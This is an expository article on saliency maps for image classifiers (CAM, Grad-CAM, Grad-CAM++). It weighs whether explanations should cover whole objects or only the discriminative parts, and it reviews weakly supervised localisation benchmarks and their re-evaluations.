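# Should a visual explanation of an image classifier cover the whole object or only its most discriminative parts?

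## Saliency maps and the two standards for judging them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "goldfinch", "barbell" or "chainsaw". Most classifiers in the literature on visual explanation are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers, each sliding small filters over the output of the layer before. The network learns these filters from labelled images, and nobody can tell from reading them why a particular photograph got its label.

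A saliency map is the most common attempt to explain a classifier's output for a single image. It is an array of scores, one for each location in the image, and a high score should mean that the location matters a lot to the classifier's output for a given class. Software usually displays the map as a coloured overlay, with red for high scores and blue for low.

Researchers disagree about what makes a good saliency map. Some judge a map by how much of the labelled object it covers. Others want it to mark only the regions that the classifier's score depends on, even if those are just a beak, a wheel or a patch of background.

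### From picture to class score

The last layer of a classifier gives each class $c$ a number $S_c$, the class score (many papers say "logit"), which can be positive or negative and of any size. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and people read these as probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

The softmax turns scores of 2 for goldfinch, 1 for canary and 0 for lorry into probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the canary score rises to 2 and the other two stay at 2 and 0, the probability of goldfinch drops to 47 per cent. So a location's importance to a class can mean its effect on the score before the softmax or its effect on the probability after it. The two algorithms described below both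 use the score before the softmax.

An invented image of 100 equal squares, ten by ten, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. A bird in profile fills a block of 40 squares, five high and eight wide. The front column is the head (5 squares), the back column is the tail (5), and the six columns between them are the body (30). The other 60 squares are background.

### Class activation mapping

Many of the maps in dispute derive from class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM works on networks whose final layers are arranged in a particular way. The last convolutional layer outputs one feature map per unit, a coarse grid whose entry $f_k(x,y)$ is high where the visual pattern that unit $k$ detects is present. The networks that Zhou and colleagues built had 1,024 such units, and each grid measured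 13 by 13 or 14 by 14.

The next step is global average pooling, which collapses each grid to a single number $F_k$. Zhou and colleagues write it as a plain sum over positions, $F_k = \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y)$, which differs from an average only by a constant factor. The network has learned a weight $w_k^c$ for every pair of unit and class, and the class score is the weighted sum

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c F_k = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y).$$

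Everything here is addition and multiplication, so the order of the two sums makes no difference. Summing over units first gives a number for each position:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y), \qquad S_c = \sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y).$$

The class activation map $M_c$ divides the class score exactly among the grid positions (Zhou and colleagues set the bias term to zero). Upsampling then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph. The division is exact only for the grid, since each grid position draws on a sizeable patch of pixels.

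Suppose a toy network has one grid position for each square of the bird image, and only two units. The first has the value 6 on the five head squares and 0 elsewhere. The second detects feathers and has the value 1 on all 40 squares of the bird. If the class weights are 1 and 0.5, the map's value is 6.5 on the head, 0.5 on the body and tail, and 0 on the background. The class score is 5 × 6.5 + 35 × 0.5 = 50. On a colour scale from 0 to 6.5, the body and tail would hardly show, yet they contribute 17.5 of the 50 points.

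The values in such a map can also differ between two classifiers that give identical probabilities. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) show this in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, using the fact that adding a constant to all class scores does not change the softmax probabilities. Adding 2 to every position of the toy map, and of every other class's map, raises all class scores by 200, so the probabilities stay the same. But the toy map's values become 8.5 on the head, 2.5 on the body and tail, and 2 on the background, so the empty sky goes from zero to almost a quarter of the peak. Kim and colleagues grant that subtracting the smallest value before scaling fixes this problem. It does not resolve their wider objection that nobody can say in plain words what a CAM value means, because the scaled map plays no part in the network's computation.

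### Grad-CAM and perturbation methods

CAM needs a network that goes straight from pooled feature maps to class scores. To apply it to other designs, Zhou and colleagues had to cut off the final layers, put a pooling layer in their place and retrain, at a cost of one or two percentage points of classification accuracy in most cases. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for surgery by taking the weights from gradients. Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map, $y^c$ for the class score before the softmax and $Z$ for the number of grid positions. Then

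$$\alpha_k^c = \Big(\sum_{i,j} \partial y^c / \partial A_{ij}^k\Big)\Big/ Z, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The derivative measures how fast the class score rises as the value of feature map $k$ at position $(i,j)$ increases. Averaging the derivatives over all positions gives one weight per feature map. The saliency map is again a weighted sum of the feature maps, and the ReLU replaces its negative values with zero.

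Grad-CAM generalises CAM. In a network of the CAM type, the score is linear in the feature maps, so the derivative is the same at every position and equals the class weight, up to a constant that disappears when the map is scaled for display. For the toy network above, both methods give the same picture. In other networks, $\alpha_k^c$ is only a linear approximation to the later layers, and the map no longer adds up to the score. Unlike CAM, however, Grad-CAM also works on networks with several fully connected layers and on systems that caption images or answer questions about them.

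Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network. One of them, occlusion, slides a blank square over the image and records how far the class score falls at each position (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020, *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*). Another, RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation), hides random parts of the image many times and adds up the masks, weighting each by the score the masked image received.

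### Bits and parts, or the whole object

Any of these methods can produce a map that highlights only one end of a bird. Researchers disagree about whether that is a fault, and two papers present the opposing views about as plainly as anyone has.

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, treat partial coverage of an object as a fault. They proposed a reweighted version of Grad-CAM partly because the older maps often showed only "bits and parts" of an object. They attribute this to the plain averaging of gradients and say it can damage a user's trust in the classifier. In their illustrations, the new map covers a snake's whole body, while the old one covers only part of it.

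Li and colleagues, mostly at Huawei, tested a range of saliency methods on several properties and found that no method was best on all of them. In their discussion of localisation, they write that "a good saliency map is not required to cover the entire object". They reason that saliency methods are meant to find the features most relevant to a prediction, which may be only a few small patches.

They still use object annotations. They would like to check whether a map finds the features the classifier relies on, but nobody has a list of those features. So they assume that a well-trained classifier bases its output on the object itself, and check only whether the map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside the annotated object. This test, called the pointing game, is older than their paper. The assumption justifies marking down a map that peaks on the background, but not one that is smaller than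 the object. Because the assumption is about the classifier, a map that correctly shows a network using the background will fail the test.

A map of the invented image that marks only the five head squares passes the pointing game. It fails the usual object localisation contest, which requires an overlap of at least 50 per cent. A box drawn around the marked squares shares 5 squares with the bird, and the two together cover 40, so the overlap is 12.5 per cent. Neither result depends on whether the network's score has anything to do with the head.

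### How one method came to do two jobs

The two standards became hard to tell apart largely because CAM served both from the start. Zhou and colleagues describe a class activation map as indicating the discriminative image regions that a network uses to identify a category, and their examples are parts of objects: the head of a hen, the plates of a barbell, the bell in a bell cote. This description treats the map as an explanation of the network's decision. But the numbers with which they recommend the method measure weakly supervised object localisation, the task of finding an object's full extent with a model trained only on image-level labels. They kept the part of each map above 20 per cent of its peak, drew a box around the largest connected patch and compared it with boxes drawn by people for ILSVRC, a large annual contest in image recognition. With some hand-tuned rules for choosing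 among boxes, the error over five guesses was 37.1 per cent, compared with 34.2 per cent for AlexNet, an earlier network trained with the human-drawn boxes.

This was attractive in practice because ILSVRC had bounding boxes for many photographs, whereas no dataset recorded which pixels a given network had used. Anyone could run the test and get a single number, so it was bound to look better than inspecting coloured overlays.

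Zhou and colleagues also linked the two jobs with an argument about pooling. Max pooling uses only the highest value in a feature map, so training does not encourage the network to respond to more than one discriminative part. In average pooling every low value lowers the result, so the network does better if it responds to all the discriminative parts. They concluded that averaging encourages the network to find the object's extent, and their experiment supported this. Two versions of GoogLeNet, a well-known network design, differed only in the pooling and classified about equally well (35.0 per cent error with averaging, 35.6 with the maximum), but the localisation error over five guesses was 43.0 per cent with averaging and 45.3 with the maximum. Strictly, though, the argument shows only that averaging encourages the network to respond to *all the discriminative parts*. Those parts cover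 the whole object only if together they make it up, which may not be true of a bird that the network recognises by its head and tail.

Grad-CAM was also used both to locate objects and to explain a network's outputs. Selvaraju and colleagues say that a good visual explanation should be high-resolution and class-discriminative, by which they mean that it localises the category in the image. One reason they give for using the ReLU is that maps without it score worse at localisation. Yet the paper also contains cases where a map finds the object without fully explaining the output. In one photograph, Grad-CAM picks out a cat, but they remark that the coarse map leaves it unclear why the network answered "tiger cat" in particular. They then multiply the map by the output of a finer, pixel-level method, and the combined image shows the cat's stripes.

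In another experiment, they used the maps only for explanation. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from a search engine, and it reached only 82 per cent accuracy on test images. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, so they checked the training pictures and found that 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set was 90 per cent. The maps were useful here because they highlighted one part of the person.

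Selvaraju and colleagues later separate the two qualities. They treat localisation as part of "interpretability" and test faithfulness by comparing each map with their chosen reference, an occlusion map of the same image. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. Grad-CAM agreed better with the occlusion maps, but even its agreement was weak. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay and colleagues similarly concede that error against human-drawn boxes need not correlate with the factors responsible for a network's decision, so they offer new measures of faithfulness. They still hold, in the same paper, that a map should cover the whole object.

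Kim and colleagues noted in 2021 that researchers had been using CAM, without modification, for both localisation and attribution, although localisation requires the full extent of the object and attribution requires the small cues that distinguish one class from others.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The terms for the two standards come from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the classifier's output depends on. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) specifies that an interpretation is plausible if it is convincing, regardless of whether the model was right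 or the interpretation is faithful.

An explanation can have either quality without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting is unrelated to how the system reached its answers. In their more serious example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false explanation.

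They draw several practical rules from this. One, that a test of faithfulness should not use human-supplied labels, applies directly to object boxes. People label what a model *should* have used, but an explanation also has to work when the model is wrong. If a classifier calls the bird in the invented image a lorry, an outline of the bird does not show where the classifier found evidence for "lorry".

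Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) apply the same reasoning to CAM in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Method A may find the annotated boxes better than method B without explaining the classifier better, since the classifier may have used something outside the box. In that case, B's lower score could mean that its map is more accurate. The right explanation depends on the image and the model, whereas a box depends on the image and its label and would stay the same even if the classifier were replaced with a completely different one.

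The objection is strong against boxes as a definition of a good explanation. It is weaker against boxes as rough evidence, which is how Li and colleagues use them, because the value of that evidence depends on how often classifiers rely on the object. The critics of boxes don't have a better standard for comparison either. Mucsányi and colleagues admit that a true explanation is not generally available, and that if it were, nobody would need a saliency map. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes the problem as still unresolved and notes that researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that the conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

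Research on images still groups the two standards together. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) list the pointing game and intersection over union (the overlap measure used with boxes) as measures of fidelity, their word for faithfulness, alongside deletion and insertion, which remove or reveal pixels and record how the class score changes. Their own comparison on bird photographs also complicates the question of plausibility, because they count a map as easier to understand the fewer pixels it marks. By that measure Grad-CAM, which marks 23 per cent of the image, does better than Grad-CAM++, which marks 28 per cent, although Chattopadhyay and colleagues had expected users to prefer the fuller map.

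## Locating whole objects from image labels

Drawing a box around every object in a large collection of photographs takes far more work than labelling what each photograph shows. In weakly supervised object localisation (WSOL), the task on which Zhou and colleagues tested CAM, researchers try to avoid that work by training models to locate objects from image labels alone.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) define the task formally in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*. Every pixel $(i,j)$ has a value $T_{ij}$, which is 1 if the pixel belongs to the object and 0 otherwise. The model is trained with only one label per image, $Y$, which records whether the object is present. It must then assign each pixel a score $s_{ij}$ so that some threshold on the scores reproduces $T$.

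A partial map is therefore an error by definition. For the invented bird of 40 squares, a map of the head alone gets 35 squares wrong. These squares count as errors even if the classifier used only the head, because the definition does not depend on the classifier's reasons.

### Ducks, feet and water

Image labels may not contain enough information to locate whole objects, even for a perfect learner. Choe and colleagues show this by treating CAM as a classifier of small patches. The class score of an image is the average of its patch scores, and training compares only that average with the label. They then assume the learner can compute, from any one patch, the exact probability that the image shows a duck.

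In their example, the probability is 0.8 for a patch of the duck's head, 0.7 for its body, 0.3 for its feet, 0.4 for water and 0.1 for dirt. A threshold of 0.35 marks the head, body and water but leaves out the feet. Lowering it to 0.25 adds the feet but keeps the water, while raising it to 0.5 removes the water but still omits the feet. No threshold outlines the duck, because water is better evidence of a duck than feet are. They prove that, in general, a perfect threshold exists only if every part of the object is at least as strongly associated with the label as every part of the background.

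The ratio that decides the matter is

$$\alpha = \frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet})}{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})} = \frac{p(\text{feet}\mid\text{duck})}{p(\text{water}\mid\text{duck})}\cdot\left(\frac{p(\text{feet})}{p(\text{water})}\right)^{-1}.$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the task has no exact solution. One can raise $\alpha$ by collecting more pictures in which the duck's feet are visible, or more pictures of water without ducks. Both remedies change the data, not the method of drawing maps. A map that includes the water accurately shows which patches predict the label "duck", although it outlines the duck poorly.

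### From a map to a mark

The box test that Zhou and colleagues used now has a standard form. Researchers rescale the map's scores, usually so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and then draw a box around the largest connected patch of pixels that score at or above a threshold $\tau$. The box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the human-drawn box is at least 0.5.

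Two versions of this accuracy are in common use. Singh and Lee (2017), in *Hide-and-Seek*, report both. Top-1 localisation accuracy requires the right class as well as a good enough box, so a better classifier can raise it without any improvement in the maps. The other version, "GT-known" (for known ground truth), takes the map for the correct class whatever the classifier answered. Choe and colleagues prefer this one and remove the dependence on a chosen threshold. For $N$ images with human-drawn boxes $B^{(n)}$, they define

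$$\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}\big(\mathrm{box}(s^{(n)},\tau),\,B^{(n)}\big)\ge\delta\big],\qquad \mathrm{MaxBoxAcc}(\delta)=\max_{\tau}\,\mathrm{BoxAcc}(\tau,\delta),$$

with $\delta = 0.5$. The best threshold is the best one for the whole dataset, so nobody can adjust it picture by picture. A later variant, MaxBoxAccV2, averages the results for $\delta$ of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and considers boxes around all the connected patches instead of only the largest.

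Where annotators have outlined the object itself, a finer test is possible. Pixel precision at threshold $\tau$ is the share of marked pixels that belong to the object, and pixel recall is the share of the object's pixels that the map marks. Pixel average precision (PxAP) combines them as the threshold falls through a series of values $\tau_l$:

$$\mathrm{PxAP}=\sum_{l}\mathrm{PxPrec}(\tau_l)\,\big(\mathrm{PxRec}(\tau_l)-\mathrm{PxRec}(\tau_{l-1})\big).$$

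Two other tests use the same annotations. The pointing game divides the number of hits by the total number of hits and misses over a set of images. Relevance mass accuracy divides the sum of the scores inside the object by the sum of all scores in the map.

The invented image shows how far these tests differ. Take three maps that are 1 on the squares they mark and 0 elsewhere.

| Map | Box IoU | Correct at 0.5 | PxAP | Pointing game | Relevance mass |
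|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only (5 squares) | 0.125 | no | 0.475 | hit | 100% |
| Whole bird (40 squares) | 1 | yes | 1 | hit | 100% |
| Whole image (100 squares) | 0.4 | no | 0.4 | tie | 40% |

The PxAP of the head-only map comes from two steps. The first five squares are all correct, so precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.125. The other 95 squares are then added all at once, which lowers precision to 0.4, so PxAP is 0.125 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.475. In the last row every square has the same score, and a square chosen at random would be on the bird 40 per cent of the time.

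The pointing game and relevance mass accuracy give the head-only map full marks because they penalise a map for straying outside the object but not for missing parts of it. The box tests reward extent, and for this picture they even rank a whole-image map above the head-only one. MaxBoxAccV2 would give the whole-image map credit at the 0.3 level and the head-only map none. Researchers describe all of these as measures of "localisation", so a claim that a method localises well may or may not mean that its maps cover the whole object.

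A box can still be right when the map misses most of the object. A map that marks the head and a single row of squares running back to the tail covers 12 of the bird's 40 squares, but the tightest box around them is the bird's own box, with an IoU of 1. PxAP penalizes this map, giving it 0.58, but PxAP depends only on the order of the scores. The toy class activation map from the previous section has the value 6.5 on the head, 0.5 on the rest of the bird and 0 on the background. Every bird square outranks every background square, so its PxAP is a perfect 1. With the threshold at 20 per cent of the peak, as Zhou and colleagues set it, the same map yields a box around the head alone and fails, while a threshold of 5 per cent yields a box around the whole bird.

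Real maps also show the gap between pointing to an object and covering it. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) found that the peak of a CAM map fell inside the annotated box in 98.0 per cent of test images from CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, and in 89.0 per cent of those from ILSVRC. CAM found the object's extent far less often, reaching 70.4 per cent on CUB and 64.1 per cent on ILSVRC in their box test, even with the best threshold. They may not have used the same trained networks for both measurements, but that is unlikely to explain differences of about 25 points or more.

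### Changing the classifier to fill out the map

Singh and Lee blame the training objective for maps that cover only part of an object. Zhou and colleagues had hoped that average pooling would encourage a network to respond to all the discriminative parts. Singh and Lee argue that a network can still ignore the weaker parts if a few strong ones are enough to identify the object. If a dog's face is enough to classify an image as "dog", the training objective doesn't require the network to learn the legs and tail.

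Singh and Lee's remedy is to hide parts of the training images. In their example, they divide a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 16 patches and hide each patch with probability one half. They repeat the random choice each time they use the photograph in training, so the network will often have to recognise the dog without the face. They fill the hidden patches with the average colour of the training set, which keeps the expected output of the first layer's filters about the same as for a complete picture. At test time, they give the network the whole image and draw an ordinary CAM map.

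Other methods erase the most discriminative regions inside the network. *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2018), or ACoL, uses a network with two parallel classifiers. The first finds discriminative regions, the method erases them from the feature maps, and the second must recognise the object from what remains. The final map combines the two classifiers' maps. *Attention-based Dropout Layer for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2019), or ADL, gets a similar effect without a second classifier by erasing the highest-scoring region at some training steps and strengthening useful regions at others. CutMix changes the training images instead, cutting a patch from one, pasting it into another and mixing the two labels accordingly.

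All four procedures gain their extra coverage by changing what the network learns, so a fuller map from one of them is a map of a different classifier. Singh and Lee write that hiding patches only at test time, as earlier work did, has no significant effect on localisation because the network has already learned to focus on the most discriminative parts.

Classification accuracy confirms that the networks differ. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), the longer journal version of their paper, Choe, Oh and colleagues trained each method on three datasets with three network designs. Average classification accuracy was 67.3 per cent for plain CAM, 70.1 for Hide-and-Seek, 69.6 for ACoL, 66.9 for CutMix and 62.0 for ADL. They chose the training settings for good localisation, so these are not the best accuracies each method can reach. But the eight-point gap between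 Hide-and-Seek and ADL is too large for the networks to be interchangeable.

A developer may well want such a network. *Hide-and-Seek* (2018), a follow-up with the same main title, gives robustness to occlusion as a second aim of hiding patches. A classifier that can recognise a dog by its legs is useful when a fence hides the face. A broad map of that classifier could be faithful, but it would not explain why the original classifier gave its answer. Wider attention can also extend beyond the object, and the ADL paper leaves to future work the problem that its model learns less discriminative regions there too.

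### The 2020 re-evaluation

By 2019, published top-1 localisation accuracy had risen steadily, from 49.4 to 62.3 per cent on CUB and from 43.6 to 48.7 per cent on ILSVRC. Choe and colleagues argued that much of this progress was not real. They had a stake in the matter, since two of them, Choe and Shim, had devised ADL.

Their first complaint was about validation. Each new method added settings, such as how much to erase and how often. Researchers cannot tell which settings locate objects best without bounding boxes, so they had used boxes to choose them, including some from the same images on which they reported results. Methods described as learning from image labels alone had therefore relied on boxes to different and unstated degrees.

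The other problem was the threshold, which most papers fixed in advance, often at 0.2, although the best value depends on the network, the data and the method. In one photograph of a duck, the CAM map peaked sharply on the face, and its best box, at a threshold of 0.15, had an IoU of 0.73. The maps from Hide-and-Seek and ACoL spread over the body. Hide-and-Seek's best box had an IoU of 0.86, at a threshold of 0.25, and ACoL's had an IoU of 0.66, at 0.35. A method that flattens the scores can therefore produce better boxes at a fixed threshold without ranking the pixels any better.

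So they gave every method the same small set of annotated images for choosing its settings, separate from the test images, and tried 30 random combinations of settings for each method, network and dataset. The search took about 9,000 GPU hours. They also added two baselines. The few-shot baseline trains a network to separate object from background directly on the annotated images that the other methods use for tuning. The centre baseline places the same round blob in the middle of every image and involves no learning.

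These results are from the journal version, which used the final state of each network and improved metrics. They are averages over three network designs, measured by MaxBoxAccV2 for ILSVRC and by class-averaged PxAP for CUB and for OpenImages, a dataset with outlined objects. The middle rows show the difference from CAM in percentage points.

| Method | ILSVRC | CUB | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
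| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| Hide-and-Seek | +0.2 | −1.9 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| ACoL | −1.2 | −5.5 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| ADL | −0.7 | −1.2 | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| CutMix | −0.2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Few-shot baseline | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
| Centre baseline | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |

None of the later methods beats CAM on average. In the conference version, Hide-and-Seek was 0.2 points ahead of CAM overall, but each network was scored at its best point in training, and the researchers later regarded those early peaks as noise. In both versions, the methods that erase parts of the image or its features did better when they erased less.

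Photographers tend to place their subject in the middle, so the centre baseline, a fixed blob, scores 50.5 on average, only 14 points behind CAM. In the conference version, two thirds of the randomly chosen settings on CUB did worse than the blob. The few-shot baseline was trained on the same annotated images that the other methods used for tuning (10 per class for ILSVRC, 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages), and it beat all of those methods. Anyone who has those annotations and wants the full extent of an object should probably train on them.

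Choe and colleagues also tested several explanation methods. On OpenImages, maps made from the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel scored 54.8, and integrated gradients, which averages such gradients over progressively darkened copies of the image, scored 57.5. SmoothGrad, which averages them over noisy copies, scored 44.4, below the blob in the middle. CAM scored 60.5. SmoothGrad's low score doesn't show that it explains a network worse than the blob does, because the blob ignores the image and doesn't explain the network at all.

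The re-evaluation partly supports the complaint that CAM shows only "bits and parts". The later methods produced visibly broader maps, but the extra breadth brought no reliable gain once each method could use its own best threshold. This suggests that much of the missing object was already present in the CAM maps at low values, as in the toy map, and that a map may look partial partly because of the colour scale. The colour scale cannot fully explain the problem, though, because CAM still missed the required overlap in more than a third of ILSVRC images at its best threshold.

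### Doing without boxes

Murtaza and colleagues thought the new protocol still gave methods too much help. It used ten images with boxes for each of the 1,000 ILSVRC classes, or 10,000 in total, which someone with only labels would not have. It also chose the best threshold using the test images themselves. The researchers asked what happens without either kind of help.

Without boxes, classification accuracy is an obvious but poor guide for choosing among trained networks, because localisation peaks early in training and then declines while classification keeps improving. The obvious way to set a threshold is Otsu's method, which splits each map's pixel scores into two groups with as little variation as possible inside each. Making both choices this way rather than with boxes lowered CAM's box accuracy from 70.4 to 29.4 per cent on CUB and from 64.1 to 46.8 per cent on ILSVRC.

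Most of the loss seems to come from the threshold. In their supplement, Murtaza and colleagues take CAM networks chosen by classification accuracy and score them with MaxBoxAcc, which uses the best threshold. The scores are 67.0 for CUB and 61.5 for ILSVRC. The toy map shows how Otsu's method can fail on a peaked map. Grouping the body (0.5) with the background (0) leaves little variation within either group, whereas grouping it with the head (6.5) leaves a great deal. The method therefore keeps only the head, and the resulting box has an IoU of 0.125.

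Their solution is to generate substitute boxes automatically. An existing method proposes many boxes for each validation image. They keep the boxes that contain the peak of a CAM map and use a classifier's score to choose among them. They then use the chosen boxes to select the network and set one threshold for the test images. With proposals from a region proposal network (RPN), CAM reached 68.9 per cent on CUB, compared with 69.2 with human-drawn boxes. Boxes derived from CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts, gave 68.0. Selective Search, an older method that merges similar-looking areas without any training, gave only 22.8, and its boxes matched the human-drawn ones poorly.

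The RPN version still depends partly on human annotation, because the RPN learned from human-drawn boxes in other datasets. The CLIP result is better evidence that such boxes aren't needed. In the RPN version, the class activation map supplies only a point, and a different model supplies the object's extent.

Murtaza and colleagues also compared methods up to 2023, and their results partly supersede the 2020 finding. The newer methods use a vision transformer, a network that relates image patches to one another instead of sliding filters over the image. When human-drawn boxes were used to select models, three of these methods scored between 90.2 and 92.1 per cent on CUB, compared with 70.4 for CAM. On ILSVRC, the best of the three, SAT, scored 70.1, about six points above CAM, while another, SCM, scored 61.8, below CAM. Some older methods also did better than in 2020. With a wider search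 for settings, Hide-and-Seek, ACoL and ADL beat CAM on CUB by four to six points, though they gained little or nothing on ILSVRC.

It is hard to say how much of the newer gain comes from the localisation methods, since CAM ran on a convolutional network and the newer methods did not. The measure also overstates how well they locate objects, because a box with an IoU of 50.1 per cent counts the same as a perfect one. Murtaza and colleagues point out that SAT scores 92.1 per cent on CUB with an average IoU of only about 73 per cent. By their count, average IoU on ILSVRC has risen by just 4.9 points since CAM.

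*Region-CAM* (Cai, 2025) starts from the familiar complaint that highlighted regions fail to cover the entire object, and reports a top-1 localisation accuracy of 51.7 per cent on ILSVRC, 4.5 points better than LayerCAM. In 2020, Choe and colleagues obtained 51.8 per cent on the same measure using plain CAM with one of their networks. The networks and thresholds may differ, so comparing the two numbers does not show which method is better, but they are a reason not to treat an improvement over one rival as progress over the whole decade.

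### Maps as raw material for segmentation

Weakly supervised semantic segmentation requires a class label for every pixel rather than a box around each object, again learned from image labels alone. The usual procedure is to train a classifier, use its saliency maps as rough first outlines ("seeds"), enlarge and refine them, and train a segmentation network on the result. *Localized Region Guidance for Class Activation Mapping in WSSS* (2025) still lists failure to cover the whole object as a common fault of CAM and its successors.

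Somani and Prasad (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, argue that the fault lies in the procedure, because saliency maps reflect the basis of a classifier's decision and were never meant to delineate objects. A map that marks only a bird's belly may be faithful to the classifier and still be useless as an outline of the bird. Retraining the classifier until its maps cover the whole bird changes how it makes decisions.

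If the seed taken from the map misses part of the object entirely, later steps may be unable to recover it. The seed can also include background. A classifier that recognises boats partly by water will produce seeds with water in them, and the segmentation network will learn to label water as boat. In both cases the map may correctly show what the classifier used, even though it doesn't match the object's outline.

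To measure the mismatch, they use SAM2, a general segmentation model that outlines an object from a few points on it. *Coverage* is the share of the area inside the SAM2 outline that the saliency map marks, and *spill* is the share of the map that lies outside the outline. A map that marks only the invented bird's head would have 12.5 per cent coverage and no spill, while one that marks the whole image would have 100 per cent coverage and 60 per cent spill. On Pascal VOC, a standard set of everyday photographs, Grad-CAM covered 50 to 60 per cent of the object on average and often missed limbs. LIME and SHAP, two perturbation methods that work on larger blocks of pixels, frequently had at least 30 per cent spill.

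These percentages are less reliable than they look. Somani and Prasad give SAM2 points taken from the saliency maps, so its outlines are not an independent standard. If a map peaks on the wrong thing, SAM2 could outline that thing instead of the object. Their paper also reports an IoU of 0.70 between Grad-CAM maps and the human-drawn outlines on Pascal VOC. IoU can never exceed coverage, because the union of the map and the object is at least as large as the object, so an IoU of 0.70 requires coverage of at least 70 per cent. The two results can both hold only if the outlines or the thresholds were different. Other work supports the claim that Grad-CAM leaves out a good part of many objects well, but the figure of 50 to 60 per cent is not a constant of the method.

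Grad-CAM and LIME also often highlighted different regions for the same photographs and classifier, with an IoU below 0.4. At most one of two regions that differ this much can closely match the object's outline, though both may contain evidence that the classifier used.

Somani and Prasad combine several saliency maps, take the highest-scoring pixels as points on the object and the lowest as points on the background, and use SAM2 to draw the outline from those points. On Pascal VOC this reached a mean IoU of 78.4 per cent, compared with 79.4 for a well-known segmentation network trained on full human outlines. The combined map did at least five points better than any single map, so the quality of the starting points matters. They acknowledge that the result depends on SAM2 correcting and extending the maps, and that SAM2 was trained on an enormous number of outlined objects. This weakens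 one practical reason for wanting saliency maps to cover the whole object, because a person who needs the outline can get it from a segmentation tool and use the map to see what the classifier used.

All of these tests assume that the object has a boundary. Choe and colleagues define localisation for images that contain objects of a single class, and even then they had to exclude areas of OpenImages that annotators had boxed only as a group, such as hundreds of books on library shelves. Scene labels are harder still. A sink, a cooker and a row of tiles are all evidence for "kitchen", but an annotator asked to mark the kitchen's full extent would have to box the entire photograph. A map with the same value everywhere would then score a perfect IoU of 1 without showing which parts of the picture led the classifier to its answer.

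## Arguments for covering the whole object

The goal of weakly supervised localisation is to cover the whole object. Explaining a classifier has a different purpose, so covering the whole object needs a separate justification. Researchers have offered three main reasons. Some say that people distrust maps made of fragments, and others say that users need to see all the evidence for a label. A third group argues that a good classifier uses the object, so a map's overlap with the object is a sign of faithfulness.

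### Trust in fuller maps

Chattopadhyay and colleagues appeal to trust. Their argument needs three premises:

1. Reweighting Grad-CAM's feature maps gives a fuller map of the same classifier.
2. People trust a classifier more when its map covers the whole object.
3. A map that makes people trust the classifier more is a better explanation of it.

If all three hold, the fuller map is the better explanation.

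Grad-CAM++ motivates its reweighting of feature maps with an invented example. Three parts of an object occupy 15, 4 and 2 positions on a grid of 80, and a different feature map responds to each part. The derivative of the class score with respect to each feature map is 1 where that map is active and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over the whole grid, so the feature maps get weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest part is therefore only 13 per cent as bright as the largest and almost disappears, although each of its positions affects the score just as much.

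Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive derivatives:

$$w_k^c=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}^{kc}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}\Big),\qquad \alpha_{ij}^{kc}=\frac{g^2}{2g^2+g^3\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}^k},\qquad g=\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}.$$

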